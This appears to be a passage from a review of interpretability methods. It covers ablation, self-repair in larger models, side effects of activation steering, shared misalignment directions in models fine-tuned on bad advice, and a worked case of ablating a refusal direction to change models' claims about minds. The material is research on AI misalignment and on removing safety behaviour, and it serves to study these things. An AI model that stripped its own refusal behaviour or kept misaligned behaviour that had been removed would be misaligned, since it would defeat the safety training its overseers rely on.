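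Another mechanism was the loss of erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes the 1 but also stops the neuron from subtracting 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The other 0.7 counts as self-repair even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but which neurons did so varied by prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation.

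### The dose law

Ahmad and colleagues disagree, arguing in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated one were already responding to it in the intact model. Earlier studies could not test this because they compared only the intact and fully ablated models. A component that switches on after damage and one that responds gradually can give the same measurements in both, so telling them apart requires measurements at intermediate levels of ablation.

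Their dose λ makes such measurements possible because researchers can set it anywhere from 1 (the intact model) to −1 (the activation from the statement's true or false counterpart) and beyond. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for much of the verdict. Swapping the core's activations for those of the opposite statement reduced the models' preference for the right answer by 53% to 57%.

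They then looked for neurons and other directions that raise or lower the scores of words related to truth or falsity, using only the weights to choose them. Of these, 81 could receive the core's signal. To measure a direction's contribution E, they replaced its activation with the value it takes on the counterpart statement and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. They repeated this at several doses of the core and found that

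E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the direction's contribution when the core does not distinguish true from false, and γ is the change in that contribution per unit of the core's signal. The direction is a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it contributes less when the core's signal is strong, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the signal on.

One counterweight in Llama-3-8B has an own value of −0.015 and a γ of −0.032. In the intact model, where λ is 1, the law gives a contribution of −0.047, so the neuron works against the right verdict. Its contribution is −0.015 when λ is 0 and +0.017 when λ is −1. According to the law, the neuron follows the same rule at all three values of λ. Someone who compared only the intact and fully swapped models would see the contribution change from negative to positive, and might mistake this for the model recruiting the neuron as a backup.

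Of the 81 directions, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero. Among these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio applies only to directions that Ahmad and colleagues selected for their truth-related words and could be quite different elsewhere in the models.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch between the fitted doses. They acknowledge that it does not show the relationship is exactly straight, because another smooth curve through the same three points could also predict the intermediate values. The fit also needed separate own values for true and false statements. With a single value, it failed on the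 new doses in one of the four models.

A negative slope does not always mean that a component works against the right answer. In intact GPT-2 small, the backup name movers already contributed 0.57 to the margin. When Ahmad and colleagues tested that model, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the dose law, all with negative slopes. The "opposition" of such a head may mean only that it contributes less while the main name movers are active. This resembles Rushing and Nanda's suggestion that several heads can perform a task and later ones do so only if it still needs doing. Under the dose law, the change is gradual.

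Rescaling cannot explain these results, because it can change a contribution's size but not its sign, and it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three directions where Ahmad and colleagues calculated its share. That limit is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30%, since Ahmad and colleagues swapped activations rather than deleting them. Deletion usually reduces the residual stream's norm, which makes rescaling more important. Directional ablation with a replacement value of zero is a deletion, so the 4.5% limit does not apply to it.

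The evidence that the law explains self-repair in general is narrow. It comes only from the name task and from true-or-false verdicts given in a single token. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and no longer fit the line. Thirteen of the 81 directions failed the test, seven because their slopes were close to zero and six because they narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that some component elsewhere could be inactive in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

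### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided self-repair on the name task into its sources:

D − H = R + B + N

D is the direct contribution that the ablation removes, and H is the actual fall in the margin, so D − H is the total repair. R comes from heads that normally suppress the correct name and suppress it less after the ablation. B is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward blocks, and N comes from the final normalization.

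Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL produced a total repair of 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression and 0.51 from the other components. Weaker suppression therefore does not explain most of the repair. This does not refute Ahmad and colleagues, because B compares only the intact and ablated states. The components behind B could have switched on or had negative slopes all along.

The most important result for anyone comparing models is how repair changed with size. Gupta and colleagues removed similar direct contributions from six Pythia models, which have the same training data. They then repeated the ablation while holding the suppressing heads and the main backup heads at their values from the intact run, to stop them from compensating. The smallest and largest models gave these results, in logits:

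| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the margin | Fall with compensation blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The ablation slightly improved the margin in the small model. The second column shows that these heads contribute about the same amount in both models, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the third column alone that they matter only in the large one. One reason the ablation affected the models differently is that the suppressing heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the intact small model and 0.2 in the intact large one, so the large model had less suppression to release.

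The large model still compensates, since blocking its responses nearly doubled the damage. Its backup response also involves more heads, with 34 supplying 90% of the positive response, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changes in so many heads may partly cancel out, but they have not tested this. All these results come from sentences built on 30 templates, and the repair of other abilities may change differently with model size.

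### Relearning after removal

*Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* distinguishes two ways patients recover. Practice can make a surviving part of the original system more capable, but after severe damage, recovery depends on an alternative system. An ablated language model can recover in the same two ways when training resumes, and which one is available depends on how the researcher removed the direction.

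Suppose that the projection stays in place at every layer during training. The component of an activation along r then has no effect on the model's error. Training by plain gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error, therefore cannot use r. It also does not correct what the layers try to write along r. If the researcher later switches the projection off, much of the old signal may return at once, though other changes made in training may have altered it. (Common optimizers that scale each weight's adjustment separately can disturb this part of the weights too.)

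If the weights are instead edited once so that no layer writes along r, training can restore the original direction. The component along r is zero when training begins, but changes along r now affect the error. A behaviour that returns after such an edit may therefore be using the old representation again, whereas one that returns while the projection is still in place must be using something else.

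Ablated directions can be hard to replace. In Nadaf's experiment, the model never learned the narrow bad advice while the reckless-speaker directions were projected out, so it developed no adequate substitute during that run. But the experiment tested new learning, and a model that has already learned a behaviour may retain most of the mechanism and need to replace only one part.

Fixing the activation along a direction that carries some knowledge leaves in place all the components that read it. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that this is why models easily relearn behaviours that researchers have tried to remove, but they present no evidence for it. A researcher could test the conjecture by training the ablated model on the same examples as a comparable model that never had the ability. If the ablated model learned much faster, it must have kept something useful. The researcher could then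 fit a new direction in the retrained model and ablate it to find out whether the ability had moved.

### Small effects and joint ablations

Suppose that ablating direction r leaves arithmetic performance almost unchanged, and that an equivalence test rules out any drop large enough to matter. The unaltered model may still use r for arithmetic and rely on a backup when r is removed, or later components may normally cancel most of what r contributes. The result shows that this model can do these problems without r, but not that it does so when unaltered, which a claim about functional organization requires.

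Compensation weakens the evidence from dissociations. If ablating a direction impairs clarifying questions and spares arithmetic, the two abilities may be separate, or both may use that direction while only arithmetic has a backup.

Ablating directions jointly can help to distinguish these cases. Let d₁ and d₂ be the falls in performance after ablating each of two directions alone, and d₁₂ the fall after ablating both. The interaction is

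I = d₁₂ − d₁ − d₂

If each ablation alone lowers the margin by 0.2 logits and the two together lower it by 3, then I = 2.6, and each direction was probably compensating for the loss of the other. If the directions contribute independently, I is close to zero. A negative value can mean that both belong to one pathway, so ablating the second does little further damage once the first is gone.

The choice of measure can create an interaction where there is no redundancy. Suppose the intact margin is 4 logits and each ablation independently subtracts 2. With only two possible answers, the probability of the right one is 98% in the intact model, 88% after either ablation and 50% after both. The falls are 10, 10 and 48 percentage points, which looks like strong redundancy. In logits the falls are 2, 2 and 4, so the interaction is zero. It is therefore safer to calculate interactions from logits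 than from accuracy.

If r₁ and r₂ are not perpendicular, projecting out r₁ and then r₂ puts back some of the component along r₁. To remove both fully, the researcher should first subtract from r₂ its part along r₁, rescale what is left to length one, and then project out r₁ and this new direction.

It can be hard to know which second direction to try. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component when researchers examine components one at a time in the intact model. Its method therefore removes the known components first, then looks for others whose ablation does more damage than it did before. The same idea works for directions. After ablating r, a researcher can fit a new direction to the ablated model's activations and compare the effect of removing it with r intact and with r ablated.

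This search needs a control, because any damage may make a model more fragile. *Conditional Co-Ablation* selected 16 of 5,000 random sets of three heads, choosing sets that lay at similar depths to the name movers and did about as much harm when removed. When these sets were removed first in place of the name movers, the method scored 0.40 at identifying the backup name movers, where 0.5 is chance. It scored about 0.94 after the real name movers were removed, so the backups respond to the loss of those particular heads. The equivalent control for a direction is to repeat the joint ablation with a matched control in place of r.

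Ablating directions in pairs can miss redundancy. If three directions carry the same information and any one of them is enough, removing any two has no effect, and every pairwise interaction is zero. Only removing all three reveals the redundancy. Removing larger sets also disturbs the model more, so each set needs a control set of the same size.

Redundancy can hide an ablation's effect on later components as well as on behaviour. In Gemma-2-9B, the core consists of two neurons. When Ahmad and colleagues pushed both to a dose of −3, 10 of the 12 directions that normally oppose the right verdict switched to supporting it. Pushing either neuron alone switched only 3, since the other still carried part of the signal. A researcher who had ablated only one neuron could have wrongly concluded that most of the 12 directions do not respond to the core.

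## When a side effect in another domain indicates a shared mechanism

A side effect can suggest that two abilities share a process when they don't. Compensation can also mislead, by hiding a process they do share. Suppose ablating the clarifying-question direction also lowered a model's arithmetic scores. The fall in both scores would be far from enough to show that asking and calculating share a process, perhaps one that checks whether a problem contains all the necessary information.

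Two behaviours share a mechanism if a single internal process meets three conditions:

- It runs in the unmodified model, on ordinary prompts for both behaviours.
- Changing its result within the normal range changes both behaviours.
- It does the same job for both.

The first condition excludes pathways that only an intervention activates, such as the dormant pathway in Makelov and colleagues' network. The second excludes information that the model represents but doesn't use. The third excludes cases in which two tasks use the same attention head but the head does something different in each, so the tasks don't share a mechanism.

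A process can meet all three conditions and still reveal little about the two behaviours if nearly everything the model does depends on it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. For most tasks, ablating the task's own set did more harm than ablating random components of the same kinds. But ablating the set found for a different task did almost as much harm. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one ranking method and 5.4 with another. In Llama-3.2-3B, the components shared across tasks were mostly feed-forward blocks, and the few attention heads among them had general-purpose roles. A mechanism shared by arithmetic and clarifying questions is therefore only interesting if other abilities, such as translation, survive the same ablation.

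### Five rival explanations

At least five other explanations could account for the fall in arithmetic scores:

- The ablated direction overlaps with one that arithmetic uses, perhaps because the prompts used to estimate it differed in topic as well as clarity.
- Later layers malfunction because the ablation creates combinations of activations that never occurred in training.
- The model's style changes. If its replies become shorter, it may skip the working it needs to get sums right.
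- The model comes to favour one answer. If it says "no" more often, its score will fall on any test where the right answer is usually "yes".
- The ablation damages the model in general, and arithmetic is fragile.

In each case, the side effect could be large and appear in every replication. A study of 67 behaviours shows that changes in style are particularly easy to mistake for something more specific.

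### The cross-effect matrix

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects by adding directions instead of ablating them. The behaviours they steered included giving examples, showing empathy and asking for clarification. For each behaviour, they estimated a direction as a difference of means over about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one middle layer of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B or Qwen2.5-7B. They studied side effects only for directions that reliably changed their own behaviour, which left 52 directions in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen.

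They tested each direction at five strengths, some negative and some positive, on 96 prompts that ranged from coding problems to angry complaints. The model wrote four replies to each prompt at each strength, and another language model scored every reply for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a 1-to-4 scale. Each entry M_ij in the cross-effect matrix is the slope of behaviour j's score against the strength of direction i, averaged over the prompts.

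Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each direction. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when Ong and colleagues steered the model towards explaining the policy behind a refusal and it volunteered more suggestions. The matrix was fairly repeatable, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86 between versions built from separate halves of the prompts.

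The measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, and the added direction alone explained 5% to 15%. A large side effect on arithmetic might therefore mean only that arithmetic scores are easy to change.

Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. In steering, a random unit vector changes the activation by the same amount as the real one, so this control avoids the mismatch in size that occurs with ablation. But it covered six entries of the matrix and used one random seed. Tagliabue and colleagues' 100 random directions differed enough from one another to change a conclusion, so this control is too small to show how often a random direction would produce a sizeable side effect.

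The scores are another weakness. A second language model ranked the replies almost identically to the main judge model, but one of the researchers, who rated replies without seeing the scores, agreed well with the main judge on only 4 of 15 behaviours. Those four did not include volunteering suggestions or giving examples, which feature in many of the largest effects.

### What carries over from steering to ablation

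Ablating r subtracts (h·r)r from the activation h, so it is steering with a strength that depends on the activation. If h has a positive component along r, ablating r should have roughly the opposite effect to adding r at the same layer, as long as the component is no larger than the amounts tested. In Gemma-3-4B, the strongest steering added a vector about 6% as long as a typical activation, so the matrix provides little evidence about the effect of ablating a component 20% as long as the activation.

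If arithmetic prompts contain almost none of the clarifying-question direction, adding it may disturb arithmetic even though ablating it would not. The range of 33% to 50% therefore doesn't show how many abilities an ablation would affect. However, the matrix does provide evidence about an argument researchers make with both methods, that similar directions must have similar effects.

### Side effects that run in opposite directions

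In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer has more room for caveats, while an answer focused on caveats leaves out other content. Among pairs of behaviours where steering towards each one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Ong and colleagues retested these opposite-sign pairs and confirmed nearly all of them.

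No measure of similarity can predict such a pair, because the similarity of i to j is the same as that of j to i. It must give one prediction for two opposite effects. This is possible even with perpendicular directions. Suppose that adding a direction v changes a behaviour's score by v·w, where w is the direction along which later layers read that behaviour:

| Behaviour | Direction added (v) | Direction read (w) |
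|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

Adding the thoroughness direction raises thoroughness by 1 and disclosure by 0.5. Adding the disclosure direction raises disclosure by 1 and lowers thoroughness by 0.5. The cosine similarity between the two added directions is 0, which would lead one to expect no side effect.

Opposite signs are also evidence against a single shared process. The two scores rise together in one case and move in opposite directions in the other, as in Dunn and Kirsner's test, so they must depend on at least two variables.

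Asymmetry only partly explains why similarity predicts side effects poorly. A symmetric measure could still predict the right sign for 87% to 91% of the effects in these mutually significant pairs, but cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in the side effects that Ong and colleagues held out for testing, and the best of five variants explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal direction did not predict effects on refusal either.

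Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how a direction changes as it passes through the later layers, then comparing the result with a separate direction for reading each behaviour. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, this method got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Side effects thus depend on what later layers do with a direction, which the angle between two directions at one layer does not measure.

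### Style as a common cause

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the cross-effect matrix. It has the form

M_ij ≈ a_i b_j

where a_i is how strongly direction i pushes the model towards elaborate answers, and b_j is how much such answers raise the score for behaviour j. Elaborate answers contain more examples, suggestions and background explanation, and score lower for punchiness and for answering only what the user asked. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards minimal answers cut the score for giving examples by 0.92 and for volunteering suggestions by 0.90. We don't need a special mechanism linking examples to suggestions to explain this, since a model that writes very little will offer few of either.

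The judge's scoring habits do not fully explain the pattern, because in replies from unsteered models, the strongest pattern among the 67 scores explained only 8.6% to 10.0% of their variance. Length alone explained at most 19% of the side effects, and a dominant pattern remained after Ong and colleagues statistically removed the effect of length from the scores. But directions that lengthened replies more also followed the pattern more strongly, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.94. Steering apparently changes how much content the model supplies, which in turn affects length, so adjusting for length does not remove the underlying change.

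Style also doesn't fully explain the side effects. After Ong and colleagues subtracted the elaboration pattern, roughly half of the significant side effects kept most of their size.

A researcher could test whether a change in style explains a drop in arithmetic scores by giving the intact and ablated models the same written working and having each complete it with only the final number. If the ablated model then does as well as the intact one, it probably failed earlier because it wrote less working. Another test is to ablate a direction for brevity and see whether arithmetic scores fall in the same way.

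Style can produce misleading results in training experiments too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models to behave badly and then well. The models seemed to recover their good behaviour rapidly, but most of this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length.

### A bias towards one answer

Two yes-or-no tests can appear to measure related abilities because an intervention makes the model answer "yes" more often on both. Researchers have faced this problem when testing whether models can detect changes to their own activations. They add a direction for a concept, then ask the model whether it notices an injected thought.

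*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) added the same directions while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also found little bias toward "yes" on plain questions, but they found more on questions framed more like the one about injected thoughts. At one layer and strength, Qwen3-235B reported the feeling of having hands in 29% of trials, and said "yes" to an absurd question about injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It said "yes" to the original question more often than to either of these, so bias does not explain the whole result.

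An intervention can bias a model toward "yes" without noticeably changing its answers to easy questions. Suppose it raises the logit of "yes" by 3 relative to "no". If "yes" was 10 logits behind, its probability rises from 0.005% to 0.09%. If it was only 1 behind, the probability rises from 27% to 88%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly found that injecting a concept changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on questions that the model often got wrong. The largest change on the questions about injection was 39.1 points.

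Control questions should resemble the real ones in format and difficulty, and the right answer should be "yes" for half of them. A pure bias toward answering "yes" or "no" will then raise the score on one half and lower it on the other, whereas the loss of an ability should lower both.

### A misalignment direction that works in other models

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from emergent misalignment, the tendency of models trained on narrow bad advice to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues compared several models fine-tuned from one released model on different data. According to Nadaf, who reviews their results, they estimated a misalignment direction at layer 24 of one of them. Ablating this direction at every layer reduced that model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and ablating it at layer 24 alone reduced them to 4%.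 Ablating the same direction in two models trained on different data with different procedures removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

An accidental overlap in one set of prompts would not easily explain this. A direction that represented medical vocabulary, for example, would be unlikely to work in a model trained on something else. Directions estimated separately in the different models were also similar, with cosine similarities above 0.8 at all but four layers. But all the models were trained from the same starting model, so training may have altered the same existing process in the same way in each. A model trained from a different starting model might not use a similar process.

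Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. In each model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how much they moved activations towards that model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Random draws would have about 0.001 heads in common on average, but some overlap was likely because all three models were fine-tuned from the same one.

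They then restored part of the original model by replacing the output of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the output of those heads before fine-tuning. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The share of misaligned answers changed as follows:

| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
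| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent. Haseeb and Tahir also copied the outputs of the three common heads from one fine-tuned model to another. On average, this reproduced 59% to 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The heads' outputs are therefore partly interchangeable between models. But this test used only nine pairs of fixed answers, and the replacement experiment used the same nine prompts.

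In Nadaf's experiments, projecting out the reckless-speaker directions during training prevented misalignment entirely, but projecting them out of a model that was already misaligned removed only 36% of it. These directions, which existed before the fine-tuning, therefore seem to matter more for acquiring the behaviour than for expressing it. About 82% of the subspace they span lay outside a similar subspace for writing style, so style probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Nadaf also points out that the training result is ambiguous. Misalignment fell to zero on all 83 groups of questions, which could result from removing a shared route, but also from anything that raised alignment scores on all questions.

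### Where the direction fails

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that ablating a misalignment direction taken from one model can increase misalignment in another. They trained copies of Olmo-3.1-32B on either bad medical advice or code with security flaws. Ablating the medical model's own misalignment direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction in the medical model raised them to 15.28%. They compared only these two directions and a baseline without ablation. Ablating a direction of the same size from an unrelated contrast would show whether the increase is specific to insecure code.

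The similarity between directions depended heavily on the format of the training data. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the direction from unpopular tastes in music and other areas. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same medical advice as code, the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.46 with the original. Changing only the format of three datasets also reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. The direction common to the advice-trained models may therefore partly represent a conversational format.

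Models with the same misalignment score can also misbehave in different ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight types of misaligned behaviour in 8 models trained on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different rates of each type. If an ablation halves the overall rate in two models, it may have reduced deception in one and hostility in the other.

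The results support a shared mechanism in models that start from the same checkpoint and learn bad advice in a similar format, but not a single misalignment direction for every fine-tuned model. Where the direction transfers, it is unclear how much of its effect depends on the format.

### Necessary, readable and reversible, but not transferable

Two tasks may both need a component for something other than the computation they seem to share. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five families of computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke checked whether ablating a head harms the task, whether a classifier can read the task from the head's activation, whether restoring that activation repairs the harm, and whether copying it to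 another prompt transfers the computation.

For clock times in Qwen2.5-7B, the first three tests gave favourable results. Ablating five selected heads typically reduced the probability of the right answer to 15% of its former value, but to no less than 62% in the other families. The activations contained readable information about the task. Restoring the most important head's activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the harm from ablating it, whereas restoring them on the answer repaired 6%. On their own, these results would suggest that this head carries the information about whether to add or subtract hours.

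But the head was carrying general context from the prompt, not addition specifically. Copying its state from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt multiplied the probability of the addition answer by about 3.4, while a control copy from a prompt with the same operation as the target multiplied the corresponding probability by 3.8. Eight of the heads and groups of heads that Quirke tested for transfer had passed the restoration test on prompt tokens, and none of the eight transferred a computation cleanly.

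Ablation aimed at arithmetic in Qwen reduced exact answers by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by up to 10.0 points on other families, mostly on clock times. Restoring the main arithmetic head while the model was producing its answer repaired all of the harm that this head had caused, while restoring it on the prompt repaired only 2%. The head seems to support whichever answer the model is about to give, rather than to add numbers. Arithmetic and clock times share that process, so the side effect doesn't show that they share a calculation, even though both involve addition and subtraction.

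Quirke also tested a direction in the residual stream. In problems of the form (a ± b) × c, a direction in Qwen clearly distinguished addition from subtraction. When Quirke added this direction to try to make the model switch operations, the model gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way, so the true rate is probably below 11%. The evidence is weaker for one of the two switches, because the added vector hardly affected the output.

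A failure to transfer does not prove that the computation is separate. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family. In a test of the method itself, adding a direction known to carry a task raised success from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. A shared state could therefore fail to transfer because the receiving prompt overrides it.

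### Tests that distinguish the explanations

Let A be the behaviour that the researcher chose the direction r for, such as asking clarifying questions, and B the behaviour in another domain, such as arithmetic. Six tests can help to explain a side effect on B:

- Matched controls remove equally large components along other directions, including directions for style and for preferring a particular answer.
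- A dose-response test removes a growing fraction of the component along r.
- Independently estimated directions come from new prompts with different topics, formats and answers.
- Restoring one pathway returns selected later components to their values in the intact model while r remains ablated.
- Joint ablation removes whatever the explanation blames, such as an overlapping feature, and then r as well, to see how much further A and B change.
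- Transfer copies the component along r, or the output of the supposed shared process, from one prompt to another.

The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Matched controls | Dose response | Independently estimated directions | Restoring one pathway | Joint ablation | Transfer between contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | B survives | A and B change together from small doses | B still suffers | One pathway repairs A and B | Little further change in A or B | B changes as the copied content predicts |
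| Overlapping directions | B survives | A and B change together from small doses | B often survives | Different pathways repair A and B | A changes further, B hardly changes | B follows the overlapping feature |
| Downstream disruption | B sometimes suffers | B may fail suddenly at large doses | B still suffers | Repairing later components helps B but not A | A changes further, B hardly changes | Little effect if the copied values are normal |
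| Change of style | Ablating a style direction also harms B | B changes with length or tone | B often survives if prompts balance style | The pathway that controls style repairs B | A changes further, B hardly changes | Length or tone changes |
| Response bias | Ablating an answer-preference direction also harms B | Scores rise on some items and fall on others | B often survives if prompts balance answers | The pathway that favours an answer repairs B | A changes further, B hardly changes | The same answer gains on every item |
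| General damage | B suffers as much | Many abilities decline together | B still suffers | No single pathway repairs B | Unrelated abilities decline too | No predictable change |

These are typical predictions, and compensation can obscure any of them. For instance, if a shared process has a backup, small doses may have no effect, and a joint ablation may do more harm than expected. Several explanations also predict the same result in some columns. Random controls of equal size can rule out general damage, but neither they nor dose response can show whether B shares a mechanism with A or merely uses an overlapping direction. Re-estimating the direction with new prompts can distinguish these two explanations, provided that the prompts break the association that caused the overlap.

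When the model contains separate components for A and B, Li and Subramani's design allows more precise ablation. They separately ablate three sets of components: those common to both tasks, those found only for A, and those found only for B. If a shared process caused the side effect, ablating the common set should harm both tasks but not unrelated ones. Ablating the set found only for A should harm A and leave B intact.

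Transfer comes closest to testing whether a process does the same job in both domains, but the prediction has to be specific. If the clarifying-question direction represents missing information, copying its value from an incomplete request into a complete arithmetic problem should make the model treat the problem as incomplete. A general fall in accuracy would not be enough evidence that the process does the same job. The researcher should also copy the value from another complete request, because Quirke's control showed that changing the context can change answers as much as changing the computation.

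For the advice-trained models, independently estimated directions agreed, restoring selected heads reduced misalignment, and activations from one model partly substituted for those of another. The main remaining alternative is that the models share a process for giving advice of any kind. To test this, a researcher could estimate a direction by comparing harmless advice with harmless code, then remove a component along it from each misaligned model, equal in size to the one removed along the misalignment direction. If misalignment fell by as much as it does with the misalignment direction, that would support the alternative.

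## Mind attribution and theory of mind: a worked case

Kim, Street and colleagues used a single ablation to argue both that two abilities are separate and that several other behaviours are linked. Their work appeared in two versions, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (March 2026) and *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (July 2026). In both, they ablated a direction associated with refusing harmful requests in three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

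They compared two things. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone believes or wants. Mind attribution is the tendency to credit something with a mind in the first place. To measure the second, they asked the models to rate from 0 to 10 how far cars, mountains, cheetahs, chatbots and humans have emotions, intentions or consciousness. Five more questions asked whether the model itself was conscious, sentient, an agent or a person, and whether it had a soul. They also put most of the questions about non-human things to 500 people in the United States. In a further condition, they steered the models with a "consciousness direction", the difference between average activations on texts that affirm and texts that deny being conscious. The July averages were:

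| Rated | Unaltered | Refusal direction ablated | Consciousness direction added | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Mountains, oceans etc. | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | not asked |

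After the ablation, belief in God also rose, from 4.58 to 4.81 on a six-point scale, while accuracy on tests of theory of mind did not change significantly. Kim and colleagues conclude that theory of mind is separate from mind attribution. They also conclude that safety training, by discouraging models from claiming to have minds, suppresses what they say about animals, nature and God.

The averages hide large differences between models. Gemma-2-2B accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in self-attribution. Its average over the five questions rose from 1.6 to 7.6, while Llama's rose from 4.7 to 6.0 and Gemma-2-9B's from 0.0 to 0.8. When asked whether it was conscious, Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.00 before the ablation and 0.15 after. The change in belief in God also depended on the answer format. In the March version, when the models reasoned before answering, belief rose by 6 points out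 of 10 in Gemma-2-2B and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. When they answered directly, it didn't change in Gemma-2-2B and rose slightly in Gemma-2-9B.

The ablation brought the models' ratings closer to people's for animals but moved them further away for everything else. Overall, the average distance across the four categories grew from 0.6 to 1.6 points.

### Comparing a rating with a test score

The first conclusion rests on a single dissociation, which could also occur if both tasks relied on one shared resource and one task needed more of it. The two measures are also hard to compare because only the theory-of-mind test has agreed right answers. A lower score on that test can show damage, but a rise from 4 to 6 in a rating of a cheetah's emotions is neither an impairment nor an improvement. An ablation that only made models choose higher numbers would raise every rating without changing scores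 on a multiple-choice test.

The test scores could also hide a tendency to agree. One of the tests, MoToMQA, tells a story about colleagues and asks whether a statement such as "Arthur wanted to help Marta" is true or false. If an ablated model answers "true" more often, its gains on true statements could cancel its losses on false ones, so the team would need to report accuracy on each type separately.

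Scoring the ratings by how well they distinguish between different entities could make the two measures more comparable. Unaltered models rated humans 5.1 points above technology. The gap was 3.9 points after the ablation and 0.3 after steering. By this standard, both interventions impaired mind attribution.

The theory of mind tests use stories about people, and ratings of people were the ones that the ablation hardly changed. A single process might serve both the stories and the ratings, with the ablation affecting it only for non-human things. A researcher could check this by rewriting the stories with robots or cheetahs as the characters.

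### How large a loss the data allow

The second test, HI-ToM, describes people moving objects between containers and sometimes misinforming one another, then asks where things are or where someone thinks they are. The two versions of the work give three estimates of how the ablation changed accuracy on it. The 90% intervals here follow from the published standard errors and 95% intervals:

| Version | Format | Change in points | 90% interval |
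|---|---|---|---|
| March | Reasoning first | −4.17 | −8.3 to 0.0 |
| March | Direct answer | +2.00 | −1.1 to +5.1 |
| July | Direct answer | +0.17 | −1.5 to +1.8 |

In March, Kim and colleagues reported p = .063 for the first of these, although the standard error in their supplement implies a value nearer .10. Either way, the change is not significant. The July result (p = .866) passes an equivalence test with a limit of 5 points, and would pass even with a limit of 2. The first March result fails because it is compatible with a loss of 8 points, on a test where the unaltered models later scored only 40.5%.

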